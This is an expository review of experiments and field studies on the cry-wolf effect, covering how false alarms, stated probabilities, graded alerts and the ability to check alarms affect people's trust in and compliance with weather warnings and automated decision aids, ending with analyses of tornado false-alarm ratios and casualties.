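Two towns could have the same average response to tornado warnings even if their households behaved differently. Suppose half of all households in each town take shelter at every warning. In the first town, each household shelters about half the time, while in the second, half the households always shelter and the rest never do. After three true warnings, seven in eight households in the first town would have failed to shelter at least once, compared with half in the second, all of which would have failed to shelter all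 three times.

The towns would also respond differently to better warnings. If forecasters raised the share of true warnings from 25% to 30%, households that match would shelter slightly more often, but most households with a fixed policy would change nothing. Those who have stopped listening may not notice the improvement.

Hurricane evacuation looks more like the second town. In Dow and Cutter's survey, 76% of residents made the same choice for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran. If each had chosen at random, at the overall evacuation rates for the two storms, about 48% would have done so. Residents had other lasting reasons for staying or leaving, so this consistency doesn't show that false alarms had divided them. But it suggests that a community's average response rate is a poor predictor of what a particular household will do.

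A small drop in that average is therefore hard to interpret. Baker found a two-point gap between people who had fled a false alarm and people who had fled a real hurricane. If the gap is not due to chance, it could mean that everyone had become very slightly less willing to go, or that one earlier evacuee in fifty had given up on evacuating and would be in danger every time a storm struck.

For workplaces where a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm, so that individual operators don't decide for themselves. Airline pilots already follow such orders when the collision-avoidance system tells them to climb or descend. A government can order an evacuation, but it has much less power to make every household obey.

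It is also hard to predict who will stop responding. In *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction*, Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang (2024) had 52 students complete questionnaires on 28 traits and attitudes, including their appetite for risk and how they make decisions, before playing the drone game. Some scores were related to how much students trusted the aid's silence, but none to how often they followed its alarms. With only 52 students, the study could have missed weak links, since correlations below about 0.27 would not have been statistically significant. But if any of these traits strongly determined who gives up on an alarm, the results would probably have shown it.

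## Does it help to tell people how reliable an alarm is, or to let them check it?

If personality doesn't predict who will stop responding to an alarm, designers can't pick those people out for extra training, but they can give everyone better information. Researchers have tried telling people how often the system is right overall, attaching a probability to each warning, and letting people check an alarm against other evidence before they act.

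### Telling people an alarm's record

In 1995, Bliss, Dunn and Fuller compared three groups of 20 students and told one group a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were. If the matching view is right, the rumour should make people respond more often.

Anyone who hears the alarm often will soon discover that its reliability was overstated, though. Suppose an operator is told that 75% of alarms are true and is 90% sure of it, but allows a 10% chance that the real figure is 25%. If only two of the first eight alarms are true, the operator's confidence in the 75% figure should fall to 10%. A family that hears a siren once a year would take much longer to discover the lie, but officials who tell it risk losing the public's trust in everything else they announce.

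In *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity* (1996), Bliss, Jeans and Prioux had 100 students answer alarms during a tracking task. They studied information about how reliable the whole system was, which students could know in advance, and information about whether each individual alarm was valid. Knowing that 25% of alarms are true can only change how often people respond, because it doesn't help them pick out the true ones.

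Truthfully telling people that an alarm has low reliability should reduce compliance only if they had overestimated its reliability. In the chemical-plant experiments, students had already learned the alarm's record through practice, so they learned little from the figures that Manzey and colleagues then showed them. Bustamante and Bliss's engine-alarm experiment also showed that people don't always stop responding when they are given a low figure.

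These experiments had no comparison group that had to guess the alarms' reliability, so they can't show how much disclosing it changed people's responses. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites evidence that people judge an event to be less likely when they have experienced how seldom it happens than when they are told the odds. If so, telling people that one in ten alarms is true might even keep them more alert than their own memory of nine false alarms would.

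### Salting the roads

LeClerc studied warnings with a game in which students at the University of Washington managed a road maintenance company. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and chose whether to salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. In an early version, a computer aid recommended salting whenever the chance of frost was above 17%, because above that level salting was worthwhile. It advised salting on 42 of 60 nights, and on 25 of those there was no frost. On average, participants followed the aid for only three nights before abandoning it. Explaining how it worked, and that its advice paid off in the long run, made no difference.

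A later experiment, which LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, also report, varied the number of false alarms. The penalty for an untreated frost was now $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was above 20%. The aid's trigger level differed between groups:

| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Frosts without advice to salt |
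|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

At each trigger level, about half of the participants also saw the chance of frost for that night. A control group saw only the forecast temperature. To measure compliance, LeClerc compared how often participants' choices matched the advice with how often the control group's choices happened to match it. A score of 1 means the advice had no influence.

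This experiment found a cry-wolf effect, although later papers have cited it both for and against one. Participants complied less and made worse decisions when the false-alarm ratio was 68% than when it was 64%, with average compliance scores of 1.05 and 1.16 respectively. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn considered this the first significant cry-wolf effect in a controlled experiment on weather decisions, though only a moderate one.

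But lowering the ratio further, from 64% to 60%, had no significant effect on compliance, trust or decisions. At 53%, the compliance score fell to 1.00, perhaps because the aid now missed 11 of the 18 frosts. The experiment is therefore evidence that false alarms can reduce compliance, but also that forecasters gain little by issuing slightly fewer of them.

The effect may be weaker than it looks. The aid with the lowest trigger gave 11 more recommendations than the one set at 20%, all on nights when salting wasn't worth the money. Participants could see the forecast temperature, so some may have ignored the extra recommendations because they were bad, without trusting the rest any less. And among those who received advice without a probability, the compliance score fell only from 1.11 to 1.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of about 40.

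Showing the probability had a clearer effect. LeClerc judged each decision by its expected cost, which was $1,000 for salting and $5,000 times the chance of frost for not salting. The control group averaged $1,084 a night, and perfect decisions would have cost $920. Advice from the aid set at 20% reduced the average to $1,050, about a fifth of the possible saving. Advice with a probability reduced it to $991, more than half of the possible saving, and raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20. Trust also rose, from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, but the increase was only marginally significant.

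Probabilities can also make people complacent. In the early version of the game, participants who saw a chance of frost between 17% and 23% salted less often than those who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. A one-in-five chance may have seemed too small to spend money on. When LeClerc combined the probability with explicit advice, participants made no more of these risky errors than the control group and fewer errors overall.

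### Advice or odds

A recommendation to evacuate sounds certain, so it seems clearly wrong if the storm turns away, whereas a forecast of an 80% chance of a storm already allows for no storm one time in five. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) tested whether this difference affects what people do.

In each of 100 rounds, students either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss changed from round to round and averaged 50%. For half of the students, protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. This version resembles a public warning, because without a forecast the sensible choice is to do nothing. The students had different information, with 30 in each group:

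| Information in each round | Paid when the chance of a loss was above 75% | Took the risk when it was below 75% |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the long-run average | 22% | 77% |
| Recommendation | 62% | 86% |
| Probability | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

The recommendation worked best when it told people to do what they would have done anyway, but the probability worked much better when they had to depart from their usual choice. The same was true of the other half of the students, for whom protection cost only 25 tokens and buying it was the sensible default. They needed the probability most when the right choice was to take the risk.

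False alarms seem to explain part of the difference. Bolton and Katok counted the earlier forecasts that had turned out wrong, including those that failed to predict a loss. Their estimates imply that when a forecast called for departing from the default, each earlier wrong forecast reduced the odds that students would comply by about 5% if they could see the probability, and by about 9% if they saw only a recommendation. Wrong forecasts accumulate as students gain practice, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, but the result held when Bolton and Katok used the share of wrong forecasts instead of the number.

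A second study, with 118 students, tested whether an explanation could replace the number. Some students learned exactly how the recommendation compared the cost of protection with the expected loss. This weakened the cry-wolf effect a little but did not significantly increase how often they paid for protection when they should have. LeClerc's explanations had also failed to improve decisions, so describing how an alarm takes risk into account doesn't seem a good substitute for stating the risk.

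Giving a probability also lets people in different circumstances make different decisions. In Bolton and Katok's experiment, all the students in a group faced the same costs, so one recommendation was right for everyone. But a 30% chance of a damaging hurricane may be reason enough to leave a mobile home and not a concrete apartment block, so a single recommendation would be wrong for one of the two households.

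### When the stated probability is wrong

The probabilities in these experiments were accurate, but real forecasters can be overconfident. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) gave some people forecasts that overstated the danger. They recruited 2,000 UK residents online for a ten-season game. In each season, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the climate was extreme. A forecast gave the chance of an extreme climate and included a warning if that chance was at least 60%. Participants then said how much they would pay for full protection.

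One group had an accurate forecasting system. A second group's system was prone to false alarms because it forecast a risk between 60% and 85% whenever the real risk was between 15% and 40%. Over the first nine seasons, about 42% of its warnings came true, compared with about 75% for the accurate system. A third group's system understated high risks, so it missed many extreme seasons.

In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast. These were the average amounts people offered for protection:

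| System in the first nine seasons | After a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Prone to missed events | 349 | 202 |

False alarms reduced the average offer after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%. This cry-wolf effect was statistically significant but small, at 0.2 standard deviations. The stated probability had larger effects, of up to 1.09 standard deviations. People who had experienced false alarms still offered more when the stated probability was higher.

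The drop was also small compared with what the record would have justified. Warnings in the tenth season stated an average risk of about 72%. Someone who believed this and cared only about the average payoff would have offered about 360 points. Someone who disregarded the number and assumed that 42% of warnings come true would have offered 210. Participants offered 305, which is closer to the first figure, so most had probably not dismissed the forecasts. Nine seasons is a short time to lose faith in a forecaster, though, and people afraid of losing everything would offer more however much they believed the forecasts.

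The experiment can't show that stating a probability keeps the cry-wolf effect small, because every participant saw one. Bolton and Katok's comparison of probabilities with bare recommendations is better evidence for that.

When there was no warning, the group with false alarms offered no more for protection than the group with accurate forecasts. This differs from the experiment by Ugarov and colleagues, in which false alarms made people distrust an all-clear. But the system prone to false alarms gave a warning in about five seasons out of six, so participants had little chance to learn what to expect without one. An extreme season usually followed when there was no warning, so they could reasonably have offered much more.

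### Colours instead of percentages

A pilot or plant operator may have no time to read a percentage. A graded alarm uses colour or sound to show roughly how likely it is to be true, as the yellow and red engine alarms did in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment. Manzey and colleagues call such alarms a good option when operators can't otherwise tell true alarms from false ones.

An alarm with more grades gives more information, but people may not use it. A later experiment in the simulated chemical plant tested four alarms built from the same detector. 30% of the containers were faulty, and the students could not check the alarms.

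| Alarm | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|
| One level, low trigger | 43% |
| Two levels | 29% (yellow), 88% (red) |
| Three levels | 18% (yellow), 50% (amber), 88% (red) |
| One level, higher trigger | 69% |

Of the 14 students with three alert levels, 10 ignored nearly all yellow alerts, and at least half answered nearly all amber ones. They more or less treated the three levels as a single alarm with a higher trigger. They still distinguished faulty containers from sound ones better than students with the low-trigger alarm did. Students with two levels did not do significantly better than those with the low-trigger alarm. Wickens and Colcombe likewise found no benefit from additional alert levels in their cockpit experiments.

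Students let the fewest faulty containers through when they had the single alarm with the higher trigger. It missed more faulty containers than the other alarms, but everyone who had it responded to nearly all of its alerts. Students with the low-trigger alarm ignored so many alerts that they lost the benefit of the extra faults it detected. The matching view predicts a smaller loss.

A higher trigger is hard to recommend for aircraft or power plants, however. The students lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm, but in those settings a miss can be much worse. An alarm with several levels lets designers keep a low trigger while making the most reliable alerts stand out.

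### Letting people check

Many operators can check an alarm against a gauge, a camera or a radar screen before they decide what to do. In the first chemical-plant experiment, students could not check, and about half of those with the least reliable alarms ignored nearly all of them. Manzey and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 80 new students, who could open a heat image that always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the students could not work on their subtractions.

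Letting students check the alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Of the 32 students whose alarms were right 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of them in the second block, and none ignored 90% or more. Most students checked nearly every alarm. As a result, students made the best decisions when the alarms were least reliable. They chose correctly after 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but after 82% when 70% were true, because students with the more reliable alarms often followed them without checking.

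Checking alarms left students less time for the other task. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, they completed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. At that earlier pace, they could complete about 0.8 of an order, worth 1.2 points, in the eight seconds a check took. When an alarm was true, checking it instead of ignoring it turned a wrong decision into a right one, which was worth four points. A check therefore gained an average of 0.4 points when 10% of alarms were true, 1.2 points when 30% were true and 2 points when half were true. On this rough estimate, once the lost time is subtracted, checking raised scores at 50%, made no difference at 30% and lowered scores at 10%.

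The students also treated the two kinds of error differently, although the scoring penalized both equally. When 90% of alarms were true, they followed most of them without checking and accepted a 10% risk of responding to a false alarm. When 10% were true, ignoring an alarm carried the same risk of error, but they checked. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students considered a miss worse, perhaps because they were playing the part of plant operators, or that people forgive themselves more easily for a mistake they made by following an alarm.

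Checking was harder in the third experiment, where another 60 students had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but the pattern was the same, and only three students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. By the same estimate as before, students now gave up about two points for each check, so checking was a poor use of time for any alarm that was right less than half the time.

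The fourth experiment went back to the quicker way of checking but gave 60 new students a third task, exchanging coolant between tanks. When 10% of alarms were true, students now ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. When 70% were true, students followed most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response only when 30% or 50% of alarms were true. The busier students also trusted the green light more. When 93% of green lights were correct, they checked about 9% of them, compared with about 40% in the second experiment.

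So a heavy workload can bring the cry-wolf effect back even when people can check. This fits the cost-weighing view fairly well, since busy students saved their checks for the alarms they were least sure about. It is harder to explain why nearly doubling the length of each check had so little effect. Perhaps people notice falling behind on several tasks more readily than a few extra seconds per check.

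The heat image was also an unusually good way to check, because it was never wrong and students could take as long as they liked once they had opened it. A tornado at night, by contrast, may be invisible until it is very close. The Carnation resident quoted by Nautilus could lose the minutes she needed to reach high ground if she waited to check the dam siren.

### Choosing a remedy

Letting operators check an alarm has the strongest support, provided they have a trustworthy gauge and a little time. It nearly eliminated the habit of ignoring unreliable alarms, even when nine in ten were false. The evidence comes from comparing separate experiments at one laboratory, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. Checking takes attention, so a control room that relies on it has to keep its operators' other work light enough for them to check.

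For public warnings, a probability with advice is the better choice. LeClerc found that people made better decisions when given probabilities, and so did Bolton and Katok in a rather different game, though neither game put anyone in danger. Forecasters need to know the odds well enough to state them and must make clear when a small chance is still worth acting on. Publishing an alarm's overall record is easy and may help people who hear the alarm too rarely to judge its reliability themselves. Its effect on compliance still needs to be tested directly against a group that doesn't know the record.

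## Does a true alarm restore the response?

After a run of false alarms, a tornado siren may sound before a real tornado, and people who had begun to ignore the siren then have a reason to take it seriously again. If one true alarm restores most of the lost response, false alarms are only a temporary problem.

There is little direct evidence on whether a true alarm restores people's response to later ones. A direct test would give people several false alarms and then a true one, and count how many respond to the next alarm. The closest published experiments instead make a forecaster or a computer aid better or worse for dozens of rounds at a time. Most measure how much people trust the source or how reliable they think it is, which may differ from how they respond.

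### What one true alarm should do

Suppose people keep a running estimate of an alarm's reliability and count every alarm equally. If they start with no idea how reliable it is, so that any value from 0% to 100% seems equally likely, their estimate after *h* true alarms and *f* false ones should be

(*h* + 1) / (*h* + *f* + 2)

Before the first alarm, this gives 1/2, or 50%. Five false alarms lower it to 1/7, or 14%, and one true alarm then raises it to 2/8, or 25%. Four more true alarms in a row would be needed to bring it back to 50%.

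People who match their response rate to this estimate would go from answering 14% of alarms to 25%. For people who weigh the consequences, the effect depends on their response threshold. Someone with a threshold of 20% would go from ignoring all alarms to answering all of them. Someone with a threshold of 5% would never have stopped answering, and someone with a threshold of 50% would keep ignoring the alarm until it had been right six times.

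People may instead give recent alarms more weight than old ones. A common way to model this is the delta rule, which moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the gap between it and the latest outcome. The table compares equal counting with a delta rule that closes a fifth of the gap each time:

| Alarms so far | Equal counting | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 5 false | 14% | 16% |
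| 5 false, then 1 true | 25% | 33% |
| 1 true, then 5 false | 25% | 20% |
| 50 false | 2% | 0% |
| 50 false, then 1 true | 4% | 20% |

The two rules differ most for an alarm with a long bad record. Under equal counting, one success after 50 failures has almost no effect, while under the delta rule it has a larger effect than one success after five failures. The order of events makes no difference under equal counting, so experiments that vary whether the errors come early or late can help to distinguish the rules.

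People may also judge a warning system as they would a person, by deciding what kind of source it is. A participant who suspects that Breznitz's experimenter is bluffing, and will never deliver a shock, would have to drop that suspicion after a single real shock, so one true alarm would restore trust completely. But people who have decided that a forecaster is incompetent may attribute a later success to luck. Early errors by a machine could reduce trust especially sharply, because people may expect it to be perfect. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) suggests this expectation as a reason people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids.

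Breznitz's basic procedure can't show whether a true alarm restores the response, because it ends with the second threat. Testing recovery would require delivering the second shock and then announcing a third. By then, participants would know what the shock felt like, so their fear could change for reasons unrelated to credibility. The chapter on restoring credibility in Breznitz's book is about explaining false alarms.

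### Better forecasts after bad ones

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) provide the best-known evidence that lost trust is hard to regain, in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. They used the road-salting game and concluded that trust lost to large early errors did not return when the forecasts improved. LeClerc's dissertation gives the details of the experiment.

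The 304 students played for 120 nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them untreated on a night of frost cost $6,000. For half of the game, the temperature forecasts were wrong by 3.3°F on average, and for the other half by 6.5°F. Some students had the more accurate forecasts first and others had them second. At the end of each 30-night month, they rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the first month of each half:

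| Forecasts | In the first half of the game | In the second half |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 2.86 | 2.36 |
| Less accurate | 2.02 | 2.02 |

The figure at the bottom right comes from LeClerc's averages. Trust fell by 0.84 points among students whose forecasts got worse and rose by 0.34 points among those whose forecasts improved. The second group's gain was about 40% of the first group's loss, so the recovery was partial.

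Trust could recover slowly even if students gave the worse forecasts no extra weight. By the second rating, they had seen 60 nights of one kind of forecast and 30 of the other. If they had weighted every night equally, trust should have recovered to about 2.30, close to the actual 2.36. But the same calculation predicts that trust should have fallen only to 2.58 when the forecasts got worse, and it fell to 2.02. The students therefore seem to have lost trust faster than a running average predicts, and to have regained it at about the predicted rate.

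Other explanations are possible because no group had accurate forecasts throughout. LeClerc left out the last month partly because many students had used up their virtual money by then. Students who started with the worse forecasts had probably lost more by the third month, which could have lowered their ratings. General boredom is a weaker explanation, since the less accurate forecasts got the same rating in both halves.

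The students' decisions suffered too. With accurate forecasts, the expected cost of their choices was $111 a night above that of perfect choices for students who had them first, and $169 above it for those who had them second. The loss was largest for students who saw the chance of frost:

| Information with the forecast temperature | Extra cost, accurate forecasts first | Extra cost, accurate forecasts second |
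|---|---|---|
| None | $140 | $179 |
| Advice on whether to salt | $127 | $169 |
| Chance of frost as a percentage | $91 | $165 |
| Chance of frost as days out of 100 | $89 | $165 |

Stating the chance of frost improved decisions considerably when the accurate forecasts came first. It made no significant difference after two months of bad forecasts, even though the stated chances had been correct all along. A weather service may therefore benefit less from publishing probabilities if it waits until people distrust it.

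This experiment bears only indirectly on true alarms. The forecast temperatures were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors included unexpected frosts as well as frosts that never came. Salting too seldom and salting too often both raise the extra cost, so that measure doesn't show that students who had seen bad forecasts took fewer precautions.

Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, also had students rate forecasts that were sometimes wrong. The students advised schools on whether to close for snow, using forecasts from four fictitious providers. In the trials analyzed, each provider was right half the time, in random order. In the first experiment, trust averaged 3.35 on a six-point scale after a correct forecast and 2.93 after a wrong one. The gaps were similar in two further experiments.

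Trust thus rose and fell with the latest result, which suggests that one error did not permanently damage trust in a provider. However, students rated how much they had trusted *that week's* forecasts, so a high rating after a correct forecast is only weak evidence that they would believe the next one. Burgeno and Joslyn were mainly interested in how changing a forecast between Monday and Tuesday affects trust. Such changes reduced trust less than errors did, and the loss mostly did not build up from week to week. They also cite a study in which even preschool children adjusted their trust in an informant based on the informant's later accuracy.

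### Do early errors count for more?

In the ten-season game run by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, some participants happened to get more false alarms early and others more late, so the researchers could test whether timing mattered. They counted each person's false alarms in seasons 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and compared these counts with how much that person offered for protection after a warning in season 10. Early false alarms reduced the offers about as much as late ones did. The researchers conclude that once people lose trust in a warning, they do not regain it.

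That conclusion goes further than the result. If people count all alarms equally, early and late errors should have equal effects, and every true alarm should restore some belief. The result is evidence against rapid forgetting, but it doesn't show that later successes fail to help. Participants also made their last offer before they could see that the false-alarm-prone system had improved. The analysis of timing was exploratory, and the researchers grouped the seasons in threes to keep enough statistical power, so they could have missed a modest difference between early and late errors.

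Missed events followed a different pattern. When season 10 had no warning, recent misses raised people's offers more than early ones did. Perhaps the memory of an unexpected disaster is vivid for a while and then fades, but the experiment can't show why misses and false alarms differed.

Research on computer aids has found that an aid's recent results strongly affect how reliable people think it is. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with the help of automated advice. After each ship, the students learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right.

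One of these experiments comes close to testing recovery. The advice was right 90% of the time for the first 40 ships. Its accuracy fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, depending on the group, and returned to 90% for the last 80. The students knew about the initial 90%, but nobody told them about the changes.

Equal counting predicts a very slow recovery here. In the group with the largest drop, the advice was right for 48 of the first 80 ships (60%) and for 90% of the next 80, or 120 of 160 overall. A student who counted every ship equally would therefore have estimated its reliability at only 75% by the end. If the student had instead followed the delta rule in the earlier table, the estimate would have recovered almost nine-tenths of its drop within about ten ships.

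Across the three experiments, students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. The latest results affected these estimates much more than they would have if students had given every result equal weight. This suggests that belief in an aid can recover faster than its overall record justifies, though perhaps not completely.

People may also change their minds suddenly, which the average would not show. In one model that Strickland and colleagues compared, people normally learn slowly but switch to an estimate that changes faster when an outcome surprises them enough. If so, one true alarm after a long run of false ones could have a large effect. In another model, people keep their estimate until they decide it must be wrong, then replace it at once. The first few true alarms might then change nothing, and the next could restore belief.

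Sometimes trust doesn't seem to follow reliability. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024) compared an aid that became more reliable with one that became less reliable. Stated trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not differ significantly between the groups or change significantly from one block of trials to the next. The participants may not have noticed that the aid was changing, and an improved alarm can't restore people's trust if they don't know about its successes.

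### Trust and response can move apart

Most of these results concern beliefs or stated trust, which are not reliable guides to what people do. In Hembach-Stunden's experiment, participants whose system missed many extreme seasons reported less trust in the forecasts than those with an accurate system, but they offered more for protection after a warning. They had probably learned that the system understated the danger, so trusting it less made them more careful.

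After a true alarm, people's trust in the alarm can rise without any change in their response. Someone who has settled on ignoring an alarm may raise their estimate of its reliability from 14% to 25% and still ignore it, because 25% is below their threshold for responding. A survey would record this as a recovery even though the person still doesn't respond. In the chemical-plant experiments, many students with unreliable alarms had settled on ignoring them, so average belief in an alarm could recover well before the average response does.

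Outside the laboratory, a true alarm tends to come with a disaster. After Hurricane Helene, Floridians facing Hurricane Milton may have trusted forecasters more, but they had also just seen the damage a flood can do. Seeing that damage could have increased evacuation even if nobody's opinion of the forecasters had changed. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare people who suffered a flood after a warning with people who suffered a similar flood without one.

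### A true alarm or an explanation

Officials can't arrange for a true alarm, but they can explain or apologise for a false one. An accepted excuse removes a false alarm from the record instead of adding a true one. After five false alarms, excusing one would raise the estimate under equal counting from 1/7 to 1/6, whereas one true alarm would raise it to 1/4. Officials would have to excuse three of the five to reach the same estimate.

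An explanation could do more to restore the response if it showed that the cause of the false alarms was gone. If engineers replace a faulty sensor, the old false alarms are weak evidence about the new one, and the estimate should return most of the way to its starting value. An explanation should help less if the cause remains, which may be why Breznitz's appeal to new information failed to restore credibility.

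*False Alarms and Near Misses* advises explaining false alarms, but it doesn't base that advice on a comparison with the effect of a true alarm. Breznitz's attempts to explain false alarms and the experiments on forecasts and computer aids didn't compare an apology with a later success either. An apology could work by showing goodwill, which would help most when people suspect that someone misled them, but it gives them no reason to think the detector has become more accurate.

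## Do more false tornado warnings lead to more deaths?

American tornado warnings are the best natural test of whether false alarms weaken people's response. Most of the warnings are false, the share that are false varies from place to place, and officials record the deaths and injuries from each tornado. Researchers can therefore check whether tornadoes kill more people in places where more of the past warnings were false.

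The national false-alarm ratio has fallen slightly. Brooks and Correia found a slow decline from 1986 to 2011, before the drop in 2012. Trainor and colleagues put the ratio at 74% for the five years to January 2014. The National Weather Service has met its false-alarm target, now 71%, in most years since 2011, so the current ratio is probably closer to 70% than to 75%. Graham (2026) reported in a presentation that the service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025. At a ratio of 70%, about 2,100 of them would have been false.

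### Deaths where warnings are less reliable

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed tornado casualties in the United States from 1986 to 2004. It used statistical regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. According to *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), the factors held constant included how often the area had tornadoes, how strong each tornado was and how much advance warning people had.

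Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio between 1986 and 2004 had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

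A fairly modest change in behaviour would be enough to produce an effect of this size. Suppose 60% of the people in a tornado's path take shelter, and sheltering cuts their risk of dying by 90%. Deaths would rise by 12% if the share who shelter fell to 54%, and by 29% if it fell to 45%.

But casualty records don't show whether anyone took shelter. As Trainor and colleagues point out, Simmons and Sutter acknowledge that their evidence for a change in behaviour is indirect. The estimates also depend on a small number of disasters. NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, noted in its reply to the evaluation by Bewley and colleagues that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone. There are about 1,400 tornadoes a year, so at most 21 are deadly. Half of the deadly tornadoes kill one person and a quarter kill five or more, so a few days with many deaths can strongly influence the result.

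Warnings have also changed since 2004. Until October 2007, a tornado warning covered an entire county, and many people who received one were never near the storm. Warnings now cover only the area in the storm's likely path. This should spare many households a false alarm, even if the official false alarm ratio stays the same.

Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had about equal effects on casualties. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. If they are right, the service's apparent decision to warn more cautiously after 2011 had little effect on deaths.

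### What people say they would do

Joseph Ripberger and his colleagues (2015) studied how false alarms might lead to more casualties. According to Trainor and colleagues, Ripberger's team first modelled how false alarms and missed events affected trust in the weather service, and then how that trust affected what people said they would do in a future tornado warning. Both kinds of error lowered trust, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would respond.

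Breznitz would predict this sequence, but the last step concerns a hypothetical warning. In the first step, distrust could also be the cause rather than the effect. Trainor and colleagues note that people who distrust a forecaster may judge the same record to be less accurate.

### What people say they did

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people by telephone in 17 counties, within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning there. They asked people what they had done and compared the answers with each county's false-alarm ratio over about three years.

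People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to act. For each additional ten percentage points in the ratio, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower. The odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower, which would reduce an even chance of sheltering to 38%. Trainor and colleagues considered this the first direct quantitative evidence linking the ratio to protective behaviour, but they urged significant caution in interpreting it.

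The study's results call for caution. Everyone in a county shares the same ratio, so the study compares only 17 ratios, even though it has 804 respondents. The fit statistics imply that the main regression used only about 370 of them, presumably because the others skipped a question. Only 11% of the households sampled took part, and 31% of the respondents were over 65.

The events also differed widely. Riley County, Kansas, had a tornado rated EF4, the second-highest category, while the two in Lancaster County, South Carolina, were rated EF0, the lowest. Tulsa and Denver had warnings but no tornado, and the Bronx had a tornado that the weather service had missed. The regression did not account for these differences. If the counties with the strongest tornadoes also had the best records, people there may have sheltered because they were in more danger.

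The ratio also covered the year of the event, so the event could change it. Suppose a county has had six warnings, four of them false. The ratio falls to 57% if the next warning is true and rises to 71% if it is false. People are more likely to shelter when they can see or hear a tornado than when nothing happens. Low ratios could therefore be associated with more sheltering even if nobody remembered any earlier warnings.

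Lim and colleagues repeated the comparison with many more people and counties. In July and August 2016, they ran four online surveys in twelve southeastern states and received 4,049 usable responses, 995 of them from people in mobile homes. They asked whether respondents had taken action after receiving a tornado alert, and used zip codes to match them to their county's false alarm ratio over the previous five years. That ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken action.

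The results of the two studies are easier to compare when both are expressed as the effect of ten more percentage points on the false-alarm ratio:

| Study | Change in the odds of taking action | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | −18% | −29% to −6% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2 | +6% | −3% to +15% |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4 | +3% | −6% to +13% |

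Given the larger study, an effect as big as the one Trainor and colleagues found seems unlikely, at least in the Southeast, though a drop of a few percent is still possible. The interval Trainor and colleagues report is also probably too narrow, because it treats people in the same county as independent evidence, so chance may explain much of their result.

The surveys by Lim and colleagues also have weaknesses. Respondents were recalling alerts that could have been months or years old, and they may have remembered themselves as more careful than they were. The surveys also counted collecting supplies as "action", along with going to a safe place. Trainor and colleagues found their largest effect on sheltering, so combining the two could understate the effect of false alarms.

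Lim and colleagues also asked how false alarms affected people's attitude to the next warning. About 58% agreed that they were more likely to listen and follow directions, but 44% said they were more critical, and 55% said they were more likely to look for other information before deciding whether to act. People have little time to do that before a tornado, because the weather service aims for an average of 13 minutes' warning and has fallen short of its target every year since 2011.

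### What people believe about their warnings

People greatly underestimate how often their local tornado warnings are false, if their answers are taken at face value. Lim and colleagues asked respondents to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 0 to 100, and the average was 39. In respondents' own counties, an average of 87% to 88% of warnings had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. The correlation between a county's actual false alarm ratio and its residents' ratings was only about 0.01.

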